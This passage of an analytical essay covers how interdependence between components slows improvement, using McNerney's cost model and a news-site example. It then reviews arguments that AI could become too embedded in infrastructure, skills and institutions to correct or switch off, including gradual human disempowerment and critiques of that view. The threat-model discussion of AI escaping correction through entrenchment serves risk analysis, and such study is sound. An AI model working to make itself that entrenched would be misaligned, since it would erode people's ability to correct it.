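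Attempts succeed less often as d, the number of components each one affects, increases. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each component currently costs 0.1. An attempt that affects one component succeeds 10% of the time. An attempt that affects three succeeds only if their new costs total less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³ / 6, or about 0.5%.

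McNerney and colleagues show that, when every component affects the same number of others, the total cost eventually falls in proportion to

attempts^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Interdependence slows improvement but never ends it, and the long-run rate doesn't depend on the total number of components. The slowdown can still be enormous. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. With γ = 1, that means twice as many if the components are independent, eight times as many if d is 3, and about a thousand times as many if d is 10. For a team that releases a new model four times a year, improvement at that last rate has effectively stopped.

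The prospects for improvement are better when some components affect fewer others. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing something that affects it, and in the long run its progress depends on whichever route disturbs the fewest parts. The news site, for example, could give the click model a new objective, which might disturb 30 programs, or add an editor's rule that reserves places for long reports, which might disturb two.

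The component whose easiest improvement still causes the most disruption limits the progress of the whole technology. If that component dominates the total cost, progress stalls for long periods between sudden large improvements. An objective may therefore have stayed the same for ten years because nobody has yet made one difficult change, so its age alone is weak evidence that it is fixed.

These results come from mathematics and simulation. McNerney and colleagues propose tests on real technologies but don't carry them out. They also assume that people try changes at random and that the pattern of dependencies never changes, and they acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this type leave out the exchange between science and technology. Because of these simplifications, the theory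 probably overestimates how much interdependence slows engineers down.

The theory may understate the problem of hidden dependents because it assumes that every attempted change takes account of all the components it affects. The owner of a fraud model can't account for harm to a refunds rule they don't know about, so they may accept changes that make the company worse off. The theory also measures progress by the same total cost throughout, so it explains how dependencies slow the pursuit of one objective but explains much less about replacing that objective with another.

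### Arguments that AI could become too embedded to correct

Some writers on AI risk expect dependence to become a problem for society as a whole. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares future AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. As AI speeds up business, companies need more AI to keep pace, and switching it off becomes more and more expensive. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would also be weaker than its rivals.

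*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a single organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to stop a system, but find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. This is close to the definition of an effectively fixed objective. Independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over can make an interruption less disruptive, so the paper doesn't regard this outcome as inevitable.

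Both works are mainly about stopping AI systems, which can be far more disruptive than correcting them. A company can often change a model's objective without interrupting its service, just as engineers replace a grid's power stations while the grid keeps running. The disruption from a shutdown matters more if a system's owner refuses to correct the system. A regulator's strongest threat might then be to switch it off, and the owner would know that this would be too disruptive for the regulator to do.

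Technical coupling is only one thing that could keep a harmful objective in place. If engineers could find every dependent system and rewrite all the software instantly and for free, old thresholds, forgotten consumers and chains of corrections would no longer prevent a change. But a news site that relied on advertising income from clicks would still have a reason to promote clicks.

Several recent arguments mostly concern obstacles that would survive this test. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns that conflicts between AI and the interests of society may become embedded in investments, organisational routines and market structures. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes physical infrastructure and supply chains that are costly to change. This physical lock-in commits society more to using AI than to any particular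 objective, because the same data centre can train a model to predict clicks or reading time.

People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), the rate at which people recover a skill depends on how much of it they still have. For example, if a skill can grow by half each year, going from 40% of its full level to 80% takes under two years, starting from 1% takes about 11, and a skill that has fallen to zero never recovers. The paper suggests regular practice without AI, like fire drills, to maintain skills.

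The paper presents irreversibility as a result of its model, but it follows mostly from the choice to multiply learning by existing skill. In practice, people can relearn a lost skill from books, recordings or experts in other countries. Recovery is more plausibly slow and expensive than impossible, but that could still discourage an organisation from switching off its system for long enough to repair it.

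Jan Kulveit and five colleagues make the most developed argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that even gradual improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces human work and thought, it can undermine direct forms of control such as voting and consumer choice. It can also remove a less obvious safeguard, which is that institutions have to serve people to some extent because they need people to function.

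A simple example shows how this safeguard might fail. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce threatens 40% of its revenue, so the government has to listen. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 10%, the same strike threatens 5%.

This argument depends very little on technical debt. Debt makes the people who control a system less willing to change its objective, whereas gradual disempowerment leaves most people without the power to change it. Easily maintained software would not prevent this, because the institutions in control could still have no reason to change what their AI systems promote. The blogger thezvi supports the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and finds all the known solutions horrible.

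*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a more sceptical reply, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over events. Its estimate, which is only a guess, is that these risks are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

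The point about good decisions is fair, but it depends on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that faithfully serves a company may pursue an objective that most people outside the company would like to change. Whether society can safely wait to change it depends on how quickly correction becomes more expensive. People have more time to notice a gradual problem, but dependents also accumulate in the meantime. In the news site's case, waiting one year did little harm, but waiting five made the change a bad investment unless the gain had also grown.

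Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that society in their scenario slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is weaker as evidence that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

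He also expects dependence to create political support for AI. People who work for AI companies, or for firms that rely on them, would share an interest in keeping the systems running, and those who had lost work or independence might organise against them. In his account, lock-in often depends less on a technology's quality than on sunk costs, routines and the difficulty of coordinating a change.

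Jedlička's example of lock-in is railway gauge, the distance between the rails of a track. A gauge ties together rails, engines and wagons at least as tightly as a score ties together programs. Britain settled its gauge dispute by Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the spread of the single standard that replaced them.
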